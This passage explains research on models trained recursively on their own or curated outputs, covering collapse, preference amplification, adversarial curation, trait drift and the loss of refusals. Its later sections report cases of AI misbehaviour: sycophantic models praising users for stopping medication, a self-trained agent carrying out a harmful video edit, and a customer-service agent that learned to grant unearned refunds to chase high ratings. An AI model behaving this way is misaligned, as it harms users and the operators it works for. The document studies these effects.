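The theory of collapse mostly assumes that a model learns from everything its predecessor produced. But the image service Midjourney shows a user four pictures for each request, the user picks one to enlarge, and only the enlarged pictures go into JourneyDB, a dataset that developers can train on. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved that if successive models keep training on such picks, they move toward whatever the selectors prefer and lose variety on the way.

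### Keeping one output in K

In their model, generation $t$ produces $K$ candidates at random from its distribution $p_t$. A selector keeps one of them, and the next generation trains on the kept outputs. Each output $x$ has a reward $r(x)$, a number for how much the selector likes it, and the selector keeps candidate $x_k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

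This is a version of the Bradley-Terry model, a standard description of how people choose. Selectors favour better candidates but don't always pick them. Given two candidates, they pick the better one 52.5 percent of the time if its reward is 0.1 higher, and 95 percent of the time if its reward is 3 higher.

With many candidates, the sum in the denominator is nearly the same for every batch, so an output's chance of survival is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. If the next model learns the kept outputs perfectly, then

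$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

Suppose the first model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1. Each round multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105, so after 50 rounds they are 148 to 1. The odds grow more slowly when there are fewer candidates to choose from. By the exact formula, they reach about 44 to 1 after 50 rounds with four candidates and 13 to 1 with two.

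Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model gave the same ratio of 148 to 1 earlier, because the two formulas have the same form. The number of rounds $t$ here takes the place of $\beta$ in the earlier formula, where the weight of the penalty is $1/\beta$. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi/p_0)$ over the outputs of the trained model $\pi$. Fifty rounds of picking and retraining therefore have the same effect as one round of reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 0.02.

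A developer who runs reinforcement learning sets the penalty and can keep it constant. When users choose which outputs to post online and a later model trains on them, the effective penalty weakens with each generation, even if nobody decides to weaken it.

### Higher reward, less variety

The update rule also shows how the average reward changes. On the scale of $e^r$, it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^r] = \mathbb{E}_t[e^r] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^r]}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^r]}$$

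Selection raises the average reward as long as outputs differ in reward, and raises it fastest when they differ most. It also reduces these differences. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with two or more candidates to choose from, the average reward approaches the highest the first model could reach, while its variance goes to zero.

Only variety in reward has to disappear. If many outputs tie for the highest reward, they keep the relative proportions they had in the first model. Selectors who cared only about politeness would keep every perfectly polite answer, whatever its politics. This assumes unlimited samples. With a limited number, chance would gradually remove some of the tied answers, as it did with the breakfasts.

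Exact ties are also unlikely, because a reward can depend on things its designers never thought about. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as planes and frogs. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images and a program kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed a plane, the generator ended up making planes. In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its own answer, whatever that answer was. The rule didn't refer to any particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some than others, and the mix of classes became steadily more uneven. In the same way, a reward for clear, well-organised prose could favour the opinions of people who write that way.

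Mixing original data into each round limits the loss. If a share $\alpha$ of every training set comes from the original distribution, no output can fall below $\alpha$ times its original frequency. For the two answers with a gap of 0.1 and many candidates, the odds settle at these values:

| Original data in each round | Final odds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 10% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 1% | 19 to 1 |
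| None | Grow without limit |

There is also a limit to how common an output can become. A selector who keeps one of $K$ candidates can multiply an output's frequency by at most $K$. If curated outputs make up a share $s$ of the training data, and $s$ is below $1/K$, no output can become more than $(1-s)/(1-sK)$ times as common as it was initially. With four candidates and a curated share of 20 percent, the limit is four times. Above $1/K$, this upper limit is no longer guaranteed, but the lower limit for rare outputs still holds. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward still ends up above its starting value. When they repeated the confidence experiment with one-third curated images and two-thirds real ones, the classes stayed roughly equal and reward rose for a while before levelling off.

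### When selectors disagree

So far, all selectors have shared one reward. Suppose instead that one group makes a share $q$ of the picks using reward $r_1$, and a second group makes the rest using $r_2$. With many candidates,

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[\,q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}\right]$$

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) treat the second group as saboteurs whom a rival company has hired to pick bad outputs. The users' average reward then changes in each round by

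$$q\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[e^{r_1}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r_1}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}[e^{r_1}, e^{r_2}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r_2}]}$$

The covariance is positive if the saboteurs tend to like what users like and negative if they tend to like what users dislike. Careless selectors, whose choices are unrelated to the users' preferences, only slow the improvement. It reverses only if selectors oppose the users strongly enough or in large enough numbers.

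Wei and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who ranked the ten classes, planes first. With honest selection, the generator made more and more images of planes. When attackers reversed a random 20 percent of the comparisons, the results were erratic, though the favourite classes remained fairly common. When the attackers chose the 20 percent that would do the most damage, the generator made mostly images of the least-liked classes. Image quality did not noticeably drop, so a quality check would have missed the attack.

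Adding real photographs moved the mix of classes back toward the original data but not toward the users' favourites. Likewise, training on old human text pulls a model's values toward those expressed in the text, which makes them equally hard to sabotage or to improve in ways people want.

Removing unusual choices is another possible defence, but Wei and Zhang warn that it could also remove the real preferences of minorities. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) use the same equation to describe a second group of people who simply want something else, rather than saboteurs, so the group's influence is welcome. They prove that the model settles on a stable mixture of both groups' favourites if those favourites are different enough and neither group is too small.

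Two answers are enough to show how this works. Suppose 70 percent of the picks come from people who prefer one answer and 30 percent from people who prefer the other, with equally strong preferences. Solving the equation for the point where the shares stop changing gives:

| How often each group picks its own answer when offered both | Final share of the majority's answer |
|---|---|
| 62% (reward gap 0.5) | 100% |
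| 73% (gap 1) | 93% |
| 88% (gap 2) | 76% |
| 95% (gap 3) | 72% |

When preferences are weak, the picks roughly average out and the larger group's answer takes over completely. The minority's answer can survive when preferences are strong, because the minority picks it nearly every time it appears. In this example, it survives only if each group picks its own answer more than 70 percent of the time, a threshold equal to the majority's share of the picks.

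The minority's answer also survives only if each batch has enough candidates. In the best case, both groups always pick their own answer when it is available. Once the minority's answer has fallen to a small share $b$, about $Kb$ of the batches contain it, and the minority makes the pick in a fraction $1-q$ of those. The new share is $(1-q)Kb$, which is smaller than $b$ unless the minority is larger than $1/K$. A minority of under 25 percent therefore loses its answer when there are four candidates, and every minority loses it when there are two, however strong its preference. Human preferences are usually collected by comparing two answers, so this seriously limits how well a variety of selectors can protect minority answers.

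Falahati and colleagues ran CIFAR-10 experiments in which each group preferred a different class. Their entropy scores show that an even split between two groups kept the equivalent of three equally common classes, and a 60–40 split kept about two. A 70–30 split kept only one, hardly more than a single group did. Five equally weighted groups kept the equivalent of more than five.

An answer that is nobody's favourite can last if everyone rates it highly enough. Suppose two equal groups each give their own answer a reward of 3 and the other group's answer 0. By the same equation, a compromise that both groups rate at 2 disappears, while one that both rate at 2.5 takes over completely. Falahati and colleagues saw a similar switch in a test with bell curves. As they moved the two favourites closer together, the outputs changed abruptly from a mixture of both to a single region between them.

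They also show that, with widely separated favourites, the result matches the weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of a fair deal. This solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, each raised to the power of that side's weight. If the first group has weight $q$ and its favourite gets a share $a$ of the outputs, the product is proportional to $a^q(1-a)^{1-q}$, which is largest at $a = q$. The deal is fair given the weights, but $q$ could reflect the size of the groups or a company's decision about whose picks to count.

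### When an output must please both sides

The outcome is very different if every output has to get past both selectors. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that first filters a model's outputs and a public that then shares its favourites from what the company releases. If the two have the same favourites, the outputs narrow to those. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive. If there is no overlap, the company determines which outputs survive and the public chooses among them.

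The first two results follow from multiplying the filters together, but the third needs a further explanation. If both filters acted on the whole distribution in every round, with many candidates, the combined weight would be $e^{r_{\text{company}} + r_{\text{public}}}$ in either order, and the output with the highest total reward would win. The company's advantage must therefore come from some asymmetry between the filters. It may be that the model trains directly on the company's picks, while the public's picks only join a growing archive.

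*The Alignment Game* also contains an impossibility theorem. When the company and the public have different favourites, the process can't simultaneously preserve some of what only the company likes and some of what only the public likes, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting distribution. The paper presents this as a general limit on recursive curation of the Bradley-Terry kind, which is too broad. If a coin flip decides which side makes each pick, and there are two answers, many candidates and equally strong preferences, the model reaches a 50–50 mix from any start that includes both answers, so all three conditions hold. The theorem is better read as an argument against making every output pass every judge, as a developer does by stacking safety, quality and popularity filters.

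### When models learn from each other's selections

Selection can also backfire when several models share data. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on a mixture of real data, each other's outputs and curated outputs. More curation gives a single model's users more of what they want, but with two models it can give them less.

Selecting for a trait can reduce it when two models learn from each other's outputs. Suppose people curate a text model's captions to make them livelier, which adds one unit of liveliness and, as a side effect, removes one unit of precision. An image model learns from the captions, and the text model learns from its images in turn. If each lost unit of precision leads, through the image model, to a loss of 1.5 units of liveliness, the net change in liveliness is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so the captions end up duller.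 Zhang and colleagues give an example with the same result, but its equilibrium is unstable, so repeated retraining would move away from it. The simpler feedback here is stable, which shows that the effect doesn't depend on instability.

Researchers tested two image generators, one with users who preferred warm colours and one with users who preferred cool ones. They added 2,000 curated images per round to the warm model's training data, raising the curated share from 50 to 60 percent. The extra images made the warm model's images warmer when at most 30 percent of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but cooler when the share was higher.

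Real data limits the damage here as well. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the share of real data stays above a certain threshold, the gap between each model's reward and the reward from training on real data alone is at most proportional to the share of synthetic data. As the previous section described, developers already train on data written by other companies' models, so their own models may pick up preferences that didn't come from their own selectors, though nobody has measured whether this happens with values.

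### Selection by correctness

A program that checks answers is a selector with a simple reward, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how good such a checker has to be. Let $p$ be the share of wrong answers that a model generates, $k_r$ the share of right answers that the checker keeps, and $k_w$ the share of wrong answers that it keeps. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data if $(1-p)k_r > p\,k_w$, or

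$$p < \frac{1}{1 + k_w/k_r}$$

If a checker keeps 90 percent of a model's right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones, the kept answers are mostly right as long as the model is wrong less than 75 percent of the time. A model that is wrong 60 percent of the time can therefore still produce useful data. For a simple problem with two classes and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that the next model is always right if the first model's error rate is below this threshold and always wrong if it is above.

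They also showed why a model's own confidence may not be enough to pick out its good answers. They trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of matrices, which have known correct values. Its first guess was within 1 percent of the truth for 20 percent of the matrices. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that close for 60 percent of the matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was that close for only 19 percent. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the first, while selecting the answers with a perfect checker nearly doubled the accuracy.

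A more capable model doesn't always select better training data. In a second test, Llama 2 wrote summaries of news articles. Llama 3 was better at summarising, but training on the summaries it chose worked about as well as training on a random selection. Llama 2's own selections worked better, perhaps because it favoured examples that were easy to learn. Selecting the summaries closest to ones written by professionals worked best. A model trained on the closest eighth outperformed one trained on the entire human-written set.

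According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), models that judge outputs tend to favour their own, and training them on their own ratings strengthens this bias.

*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) analyses how much outside help a model needs when it trains on its own checked answers. The model tries each question several times, a checker keeps the right answers, and an outside source attempts the questions the model failed. The next model trains on both sets of answers. If the source answers at least a fraction $\beta$ of those questions correctly, the share still unsolved after $t$ rounds is at most about $(1-\beta)^t$. A source that is right only one time in ten leaves fewer than 1 percent of questions unsolved after 44 rounds. This assumes a perfect checker and a model that reproduces its training data exactly.

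In practice the gains were smaller but clear. These are the results for Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, on school mathematics questions that were not in its training data:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 21.9% |
| Five rounds on all its own answers | 15.3% |
| Five rounds on its correct answers | 37.1% |
| Five rounds on its correct answers, with outside help on failures | 44.6% |
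| One round on human-written solutions | 36.9% |

With selection, the model improved instead of declining, and training on the filtered answers worked as well as training on human solutions. The "outside help" was a copy of the original Gemma, which made extra attempts at the hard questions. The only human input to the selection was the answer key. Selection also helped on a smaller set of programming tasks, but the extra attempts made little difference on new problems.

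*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses how a checker's bias affects a model over many rounds of linear regression. Each round adds more of the checker's knowledge and weakens the influence of the original data, so the model converges on the centre of the checker's beliefs. An unbiased checker leads it to the truth. With a slightly biased one, the model improves at first, because selection removes random errors, and then levels off or gets worse. Few moral questions have known answers to check against, so a team that judged a moral filter by its first few rounds could easily mistake this early improvement for proof that the filter was sound.

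### What does it mean to optimise human preferences?

The title of Ferbach and colleagues' paper is accurate if "human preferences" means the reward that best explains the selectors' choices. Several steps separate that reward from what people in general value.

The people whose preferences guide selection are rarely representative of humanity. Ferbach and colleagues give the example of Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a dataset of image ratings. According to its documentation, the raters came mostly from Western, educated and rich societies. Developers trained a reward model on those ratings and used it to choose images for another dataset, LAION-Aesthetics, so the taste of a small group shaped what later image generators learned.

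Summarising many people's preferences with one reward also loses their disagreement. If 60 percent of raters prefer one answer and 40 percent prefer another, a reward model fitted to all of their choices scores the majority's answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Starting from even odds, ten rounds of selection with many candidates raise the odds of the majority's answer to 58 to 1. The resulting model almost never gives the answer that 40 percent of raters preferred, even though the reward model was accurate.

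Even when selectors all agree, they may not want the resulting mix of outputs, because they judge each output separately and nobody votes on the mix as a whole. Someone who slightly prefers a flattering reply each time may still dislike an assistant that only flatters. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) describes a similar problem in image generators trained on human taste, which produce nearly identical faces from similar angles, and attributes this to rewards that score each image separately. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) warns that repeated training on user feedback can amplify a behavioural trait in the same way.

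Most of these proofs keep the reward fixed while the model changes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets users' tastes move toward whatever the current model produces. If the models train only on curated outputs, one item still ends up dominating, but it could be any of several. Users may end up satisfied with a result they would not have chosen at the beginning.

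## Do a model's traits grow or fade when it trains on its own outputs?

When a model only imitates earlier outputs, its traits usually hold steady or fade. They grow more reliably when each round also trains the model to move away from its earlier answers. This evidence comes from a few teams that tracked specific traits, such as flattery or political lean, through repeated training. It is the most direct evidence so far on value drift, although most of these traits are much simpler than values.

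### Seven planted traits

The broadest test is in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Researchers at the University of Chicago fine-tuned a model on a small set of machine-written examples, the seed set, to give it one of seven traits. They then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs.

| Trait | Typical behaviour |
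|---|---|
| Bliss | Answers in gushing, mystical language |
| Luck | Treats everyday events as signs of good fortune |
| Hopelessness | Gives up on the user's problem |
| Sycophancy | Praises any plan, even replacing all one's books with rocks |
| Misanthropy | Is cynical about human nature |
| Pessimism about NVIDIA | Warns against buying the chipmaker's shares |
| Misalignment | Gives harmful advice, such as putting a whole bonus into one start-up |

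In the chat version of the experiment, the seeded model answered open-ended questions about work, health and daily life, and the next model trained on those answers. Every model started from the same original model, so the answers were the only link between generations. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored each model's replies to 12 test questions for the trait and for coherence, each on a scale from 1 to 100.

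A run counted as amplification if

$$\max_{j\ge 4}\,(s_j - s_0) \ge 15$$

where $s_0$ is the seeded model's trait score and $s_j$ is the score $j$ rounds later. The 15-point margin keeps noise in the scores from passing as growth. The rule is generous in one way, because a single high score from the fourth round on is enough. It is strict in another, because a model that starts at 90 has no room to rise by 15.

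Traits grew rarely and erratically. The luck trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 seed examples it nearly vanished by the sixth round. More data made traits last but didn't make them grow. The bliss trait stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 answers per round, and in a longer test it survived for 20 rounds, as sampling theory would predict. A harmful trait could therefore persist once it entered a line of models.

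The researchers then used new random numbers to rerun the cases in which a trait had grown. In half of the reruns they kept the original seeded model, and in the other half they retrained it too.

| Trait | Grew again with the same seeded model | Grew again with a retrained seeded model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, each model built on the last | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
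| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Luck | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pessimism about NVIDIA | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The total of 1 in 170 makes growth look more fragile than it is. The seed sets were so small that two extra examples could turn a model that barely showed hopelessness into one that showed it strongly. Many retrained models therefore never acquired the trait, so it couldn't grow. The 43 in 170 isn't a typical rate either, because the researchers reran only cases that had already shown growth.

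A second version of the experiment imitates pretraining and gives a better idea of how often traits grow. Each model wrote free-form documents from neutral openings, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, and the next model trained on them. The researchers tested three traits on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Of 270 runs, 12 met the rule for amplification: five for bliss, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for misalignment.

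That is 4.4 percent, and some of the 12 may be noise. The researchers couldn't tell from the replies in one apparent case of growing bliss whether the trait had really grown. In the clearest cases, a trait grew when each model learned from 30 documents but held steady or faded with 50. Developers train on millions of documents, so the tendency of traits to persist in larger samples is more relevant to them than erratic growth in tiny ones. Still, these cases held up better than those in the chat version, and some recurred when the training settings changed.

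### Why preference training made traits grow

The third version used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common post-training method that learns from pairs of answers. One answer in each pair is marked as chosen, $y^+$, and the other as rejected, $y^-$. Training reduces the loss

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

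Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

In each round, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. This simulates users who always prefer the newest model, though no person judged the answers. Each round trained the latest model further, also using it as the reference model.

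Traits grew in this version across a wide range of settings. Luck and bliss rose strongly, in some runs to an extreme, while misanthropy rose moderately and misalignment barely rose. The chosen answers show more of the trait than the rejected ones, so every round pushes the model further towards it. If each round triples the odds of a reply that mentions fate, odds that start at 1 to 100 reach 2.4 to 1 after five rounds. This is the same kind of compounding as in the formula for repeated selection.

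When the researchers restarted every round from the original model, the growth mostly stopped. In the example, each round then makes the same push from the same starting point, so the odds stay at 3 to 100.

This protection probably depends on keeping the rounds short. If DPO ran until the loss could fall no further, the new model would satisfy

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{chosen}}(y)}{p_{\text{rejected}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

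where $p_{\text{chosen}}$ and $p_{\text{rejected}}$ are the distributions that the two sets of answers come from. With restarts, the original model is both the reference and the source of rejected answers. Each round would then multiply the latest model's deviation from the original, measured in log-odds, by $1/\beta$. The experiments used values of $\beta$ from 0.025 to 0.4, so the deviation would grow at least 2.5-fold per round despite the restarts.

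Most rounds made one pass over 40 to 160 pairs at a low learning rate and stopped far short of that point. The only restarted runs in which a trait rose used a large dataset and a learning rate that never declined, and the trait stopped rising after the second round.

The researchers attribute amplification mostly to continual post-training, but continuing from the latest model isn't enough. No trait clearly grew when they repeatedly trained one small model on its own documents, without restarts or rejected answers, so the contrast between chosen and rejected answers also seems necessary. The rejected answers don't have to come from the original model, because the luck trait also grew when they came from the model two rounds earlier.

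### Does growth make a model incoherent?

In the two imitation versions, when a trait grew, it usually ruined the model's writing. One model scored close to the maximum for luck with replies that were mostly emojis. Models with growing hopelessness repeated apologies or echoed the user's question. The researchers see this as a natural defence, since developers would notice such a model and not release it.

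This defence was only partly effective against continual DPO. Coherence scores stayed fairly high in most runs, although sentences had become very short by the fourth round. The models' wording also became less predictable at first, so the trait wasn't growing simply because the models were repeating a few stock phrases.

Sycophancy was another exception, even in the chat version. Where it grew, the models still wrote fluently while praising users for stopping their medication or choosing essential oils over surgery. A coherence check would be least useful for detecting sycophancy, which users are also likely to reward. The researchers call it a natural candidate for growth under preference training, but their DPO experiments covered only luck, bliss, misanthropy and misalignment.

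### Political lean can grow, shrink or reverse

Earlier work had suggested that bias just keeps growing. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on its own continuations of political text. The model leaned right, and it leaned further right with each round.

Accounts differ on how well the remedies worked. The 2024 version of the paper reports that accumulation and another remedy, preservation, effectively reduced both the growing bias and model collapse. Holistic AI, where several of the researchers work, reports on its *Bias Amplification* page that no remedy stopped the bias from growing, even when collapse was under control. Both report that different groups of neurons drove the bias and the collapse. If so, a developer can't assume that preventing one will prevent the other.

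Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, found that the direction of political drift depends on the human data. They ran chains of 20 generations on Twitter and Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. In each generation, they fine-tuned a fresh base model, picked from four with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on a sample from a growing pool of text. They then added the model's outputs and new human text to the pool.

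Losses in quality and variety depended on the synthetic share of each addition. In one set of tweets, there was little change when a sixteenth of the new text was synthetic. The losses were larger at an eighth and a quarter, and levelled off from about half. Other datasets behaved differently, so this threshold isn't general. On Wikipedia, the biggest losses came at intermediate shares.

Kovač and colleagues then ran 1,600 chains on smaller clusters of text to find out which kinds of human data lead to less damage. Losses tended to be larger when the data had more varied wording and smaller when it was of higher quality. Quality also tended to hold up better when the data covered more varied meanings. When the models trained on all three sites together, only 3 of the 21 significant effects crossed from one site to another. Drift in one kind of writing may therefore leave other kinds mostly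 unaffected, at least in quality and variety.

The political test used tweets by American senators, with the share from the left ranging from 0 to 100 percent. A larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, rated the political lean of the outputs. Strong initial leans in either direction became milder. A moderate left-wing lean grew, while a moderate right-wing lean turned into a left-wing one.

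One steady pull towards a point slightly left of centre could produce all of these results. Put the far left at −1 and the far right at +1, and suppose that training moves the average lean halfway towards −0.2:

| Human data | Lean at the start | Lean at the end | Effect on bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly left | −0.8 | −0.5 | Shrinks |
| Slightly left | −0.1 | −0.15 | Grows |
| Slightly right | +0.1 | −0.05 | Reverses |
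| Strongly right | +0.8 | +0.3 | Shrinks |

This resembles the iterated-learning experiments, in which chains moved towards what the learner already tended to produce. GPT-2 could have drifted right for the same reason, if its own tendencies and its training data put the point it was moving towards to the right of where it started. Whether bias grows would then depend on where a chain starts relative to that point, so one experiment in which bias grew can't show that recursive training generally makes models more extreme.

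In the senators' tweets, the share of extreme posts on both sides fell and the share of neutral posts rose, while the share of moderate posts stayed about the same. The chain was losing the most strongly held positions in its human data, which are part of the tail, even if some people would welcome milder politics.

### Refusals fall when success is the only reward

Reinforcement learning can work without example answers, and in a method called Absolute Zero, people don't supply the problems either. One model invents coding problems and then tries to solve them. A program runs the code, and the model earns rewards for correct solutions and for problems it can learn from.

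Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested the safety of models before and after this training. One test used the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, and another asked for 160 pieces of malicious code.

| Starting model | Safe responses on HarmBench | Refusals to write malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base, 7 billion parameters | 64.0% → 59.5% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5 base, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | Not tested |
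| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The smaller coding model refused about 50 of the 160 malicious requests before training and one afterwards. All four models also became less safe on two other sets of harmful requests. Shao and colleagues repeated the training with the 7-billion-parameter models, tested them every 10 steps, and found that safety declined gradually.

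A similar change occurred in SEAgent, a program that operates a computer and chooses practice tasks based on its recent failures. Before training on these tasks, SEAgent refused to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers. Afterwards it carried out the request. Across a range of risky computer tasks, the share that ended in unsafe behaviour rose from 39.5 to 55.3 percent, although it fell for tasks involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots.

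Models that have been through full assistant training have more refusals to lose. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, started with three such models and trained them for 500 steps on mathematics problems of their own making. They measured refusals on 520 harmful requests:

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 99.0% | 69.9% |
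| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 96.2% | 72.1% |

Absolute Zero produced a similar fall in the same models. The refusal rate dropped by 15 to 20 points within the first 200 steps, then levelled off at around 70 to 75 percent. Liu, Fu and Ho expect longer training to lower it further, but the flattening curves give little support for that.

### New goals or a lost habit?

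The models may have refused less often because they had acquired a new goal, such as completing tasks no matter what, or because they had lost a habit that nothing in the new training maintained, since the reward depends only on whether an answer is right. Shao and colleagues found that safety declined even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. They describe SEAgent's change as "catastrophic forgetting", the standard term for losing one skill while learning another.

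The strongest evidence that a model can lose a habit comes from Liu, Fu and Ho, who were trying to prevent the loss. They split each model's internal activity into many small features and identified the less than 2 percent that drive refusals. Switching these off cut the Llama model's refusal rate from 96 to 49 percent, while changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect.

The researchers then repeated the self-training with a penalty for altering the refusal features. The refusal rate stayed above 95 percent, and the models improved at their tasks about as much as before. If the training had created a goal that refusals obstruct, protecting the refusals should have reduced performance somewhat. However, a strong penalty also makes a model refuse harmless requests more often. At the setting the researchers recommend, that rate was just under 18 percent.

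A short round of safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, recovering about 70 percent of the loss. The two base models, which had not been through full assistant training, lost only 4.5 and 7.8 points on HarmBench, while the assistants lost 23 to 29. The tests and training differed, but these results also fit the idea that self-training wears away what assistant training added.

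Forgetting can't explain everything, though, because refusals also fell in another experiment where Shao and colleagues left a model's weights unchanged and only let it collect notes. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion parameters, summarised its strategies from past programming tasks. When given these notes, it refused 54.4 percent of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4 percent. An instruction to treat the notes only as a reference raised the refusal rate to 66.9 percent. The model still had whatever its safety training had taught it, so a strong focus on completing tasks can apparently suppress refusals without erasing them.

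One simulated customer-service agent came closer to acquiring a new aim. It behaved safely for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was offering refunds whether or not customers were entitled to them, because earlier refunds had received high ratings. It had learned to pursue ratings instead of what the company wanted, but it stored this lesson in its memory, not its weights.

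Refusal tests are a poor way to look for new goals, because a model can help with a harmful request simply by doing what its user wants, without having any goal of its own. More relevant tests would measure whether self-training makes a model seek resources it doesn't need or resist being switched off.

The refusal results also fit those for the seven planted traits. Developers add refusals with a fairly small amount of late training, and the Chicago researchers used even less to plant their traits. Both refusals and planted traits can fade when later training doesn't reinforce them. Attitudes that a model learns from trillions of words of human text may last much longer, but none of these experiments tested that.

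### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trait that grew in the company's commercial models. The word "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's answers after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Later models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures even more often, usually in metaphors.

OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses did. The likely cause was a reward meant to encourage playful language. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

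The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI confirms that it used model-generated answers for later fine-tuning, and it found "goblin" or "gremlin" in many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes the word more common, answers containing the word enter the fine-tuning data, and the next model uses it more readily.

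OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had it, but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. The account doesn't show how much of this came from reused answers. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, and it told GPT-5.5 to avoid them in Codex, its programming tool.

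The habit was harmless and easy to count, but it still took months to trace. A slight bias in moral advice can't be found by searching for a single word, so the same training loop could strengthen it more before anyone noticed.

### How well do these tests measure values?

Most of the models in these experiments are far smaller than current commercial ones. The Chicago researchers repeated some of their chat tests on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and saw the same erratic pattern, which suggests that it isn't limited to very small models. But even their largest training sets were far smaller than the ones developers use.

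The traits are also narrow. A belief in luck is closer to a style than to a moral commitment, and the judge for the NVIDIA trait actually scored general caution. Even refusal is an imperfect measure of concern about harm, because a model can refuse automatically. Researchers deliberately added most of these traits, so when a trait fades, the model may only be returning to its earlier behaviour.

Other models did most of the scoring, and it is unclear how small a change they can detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the example of a study in which the rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4 to 0.9 percent. Nobody can tell whether that rise is real without knowing how much the rate varies between two tests of an unchanged model. Kaplan therefore compares each model with itself first, then fine-tunes it on medical advice with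 a known share of subtly harmful answers to see how small a change the test can detect.

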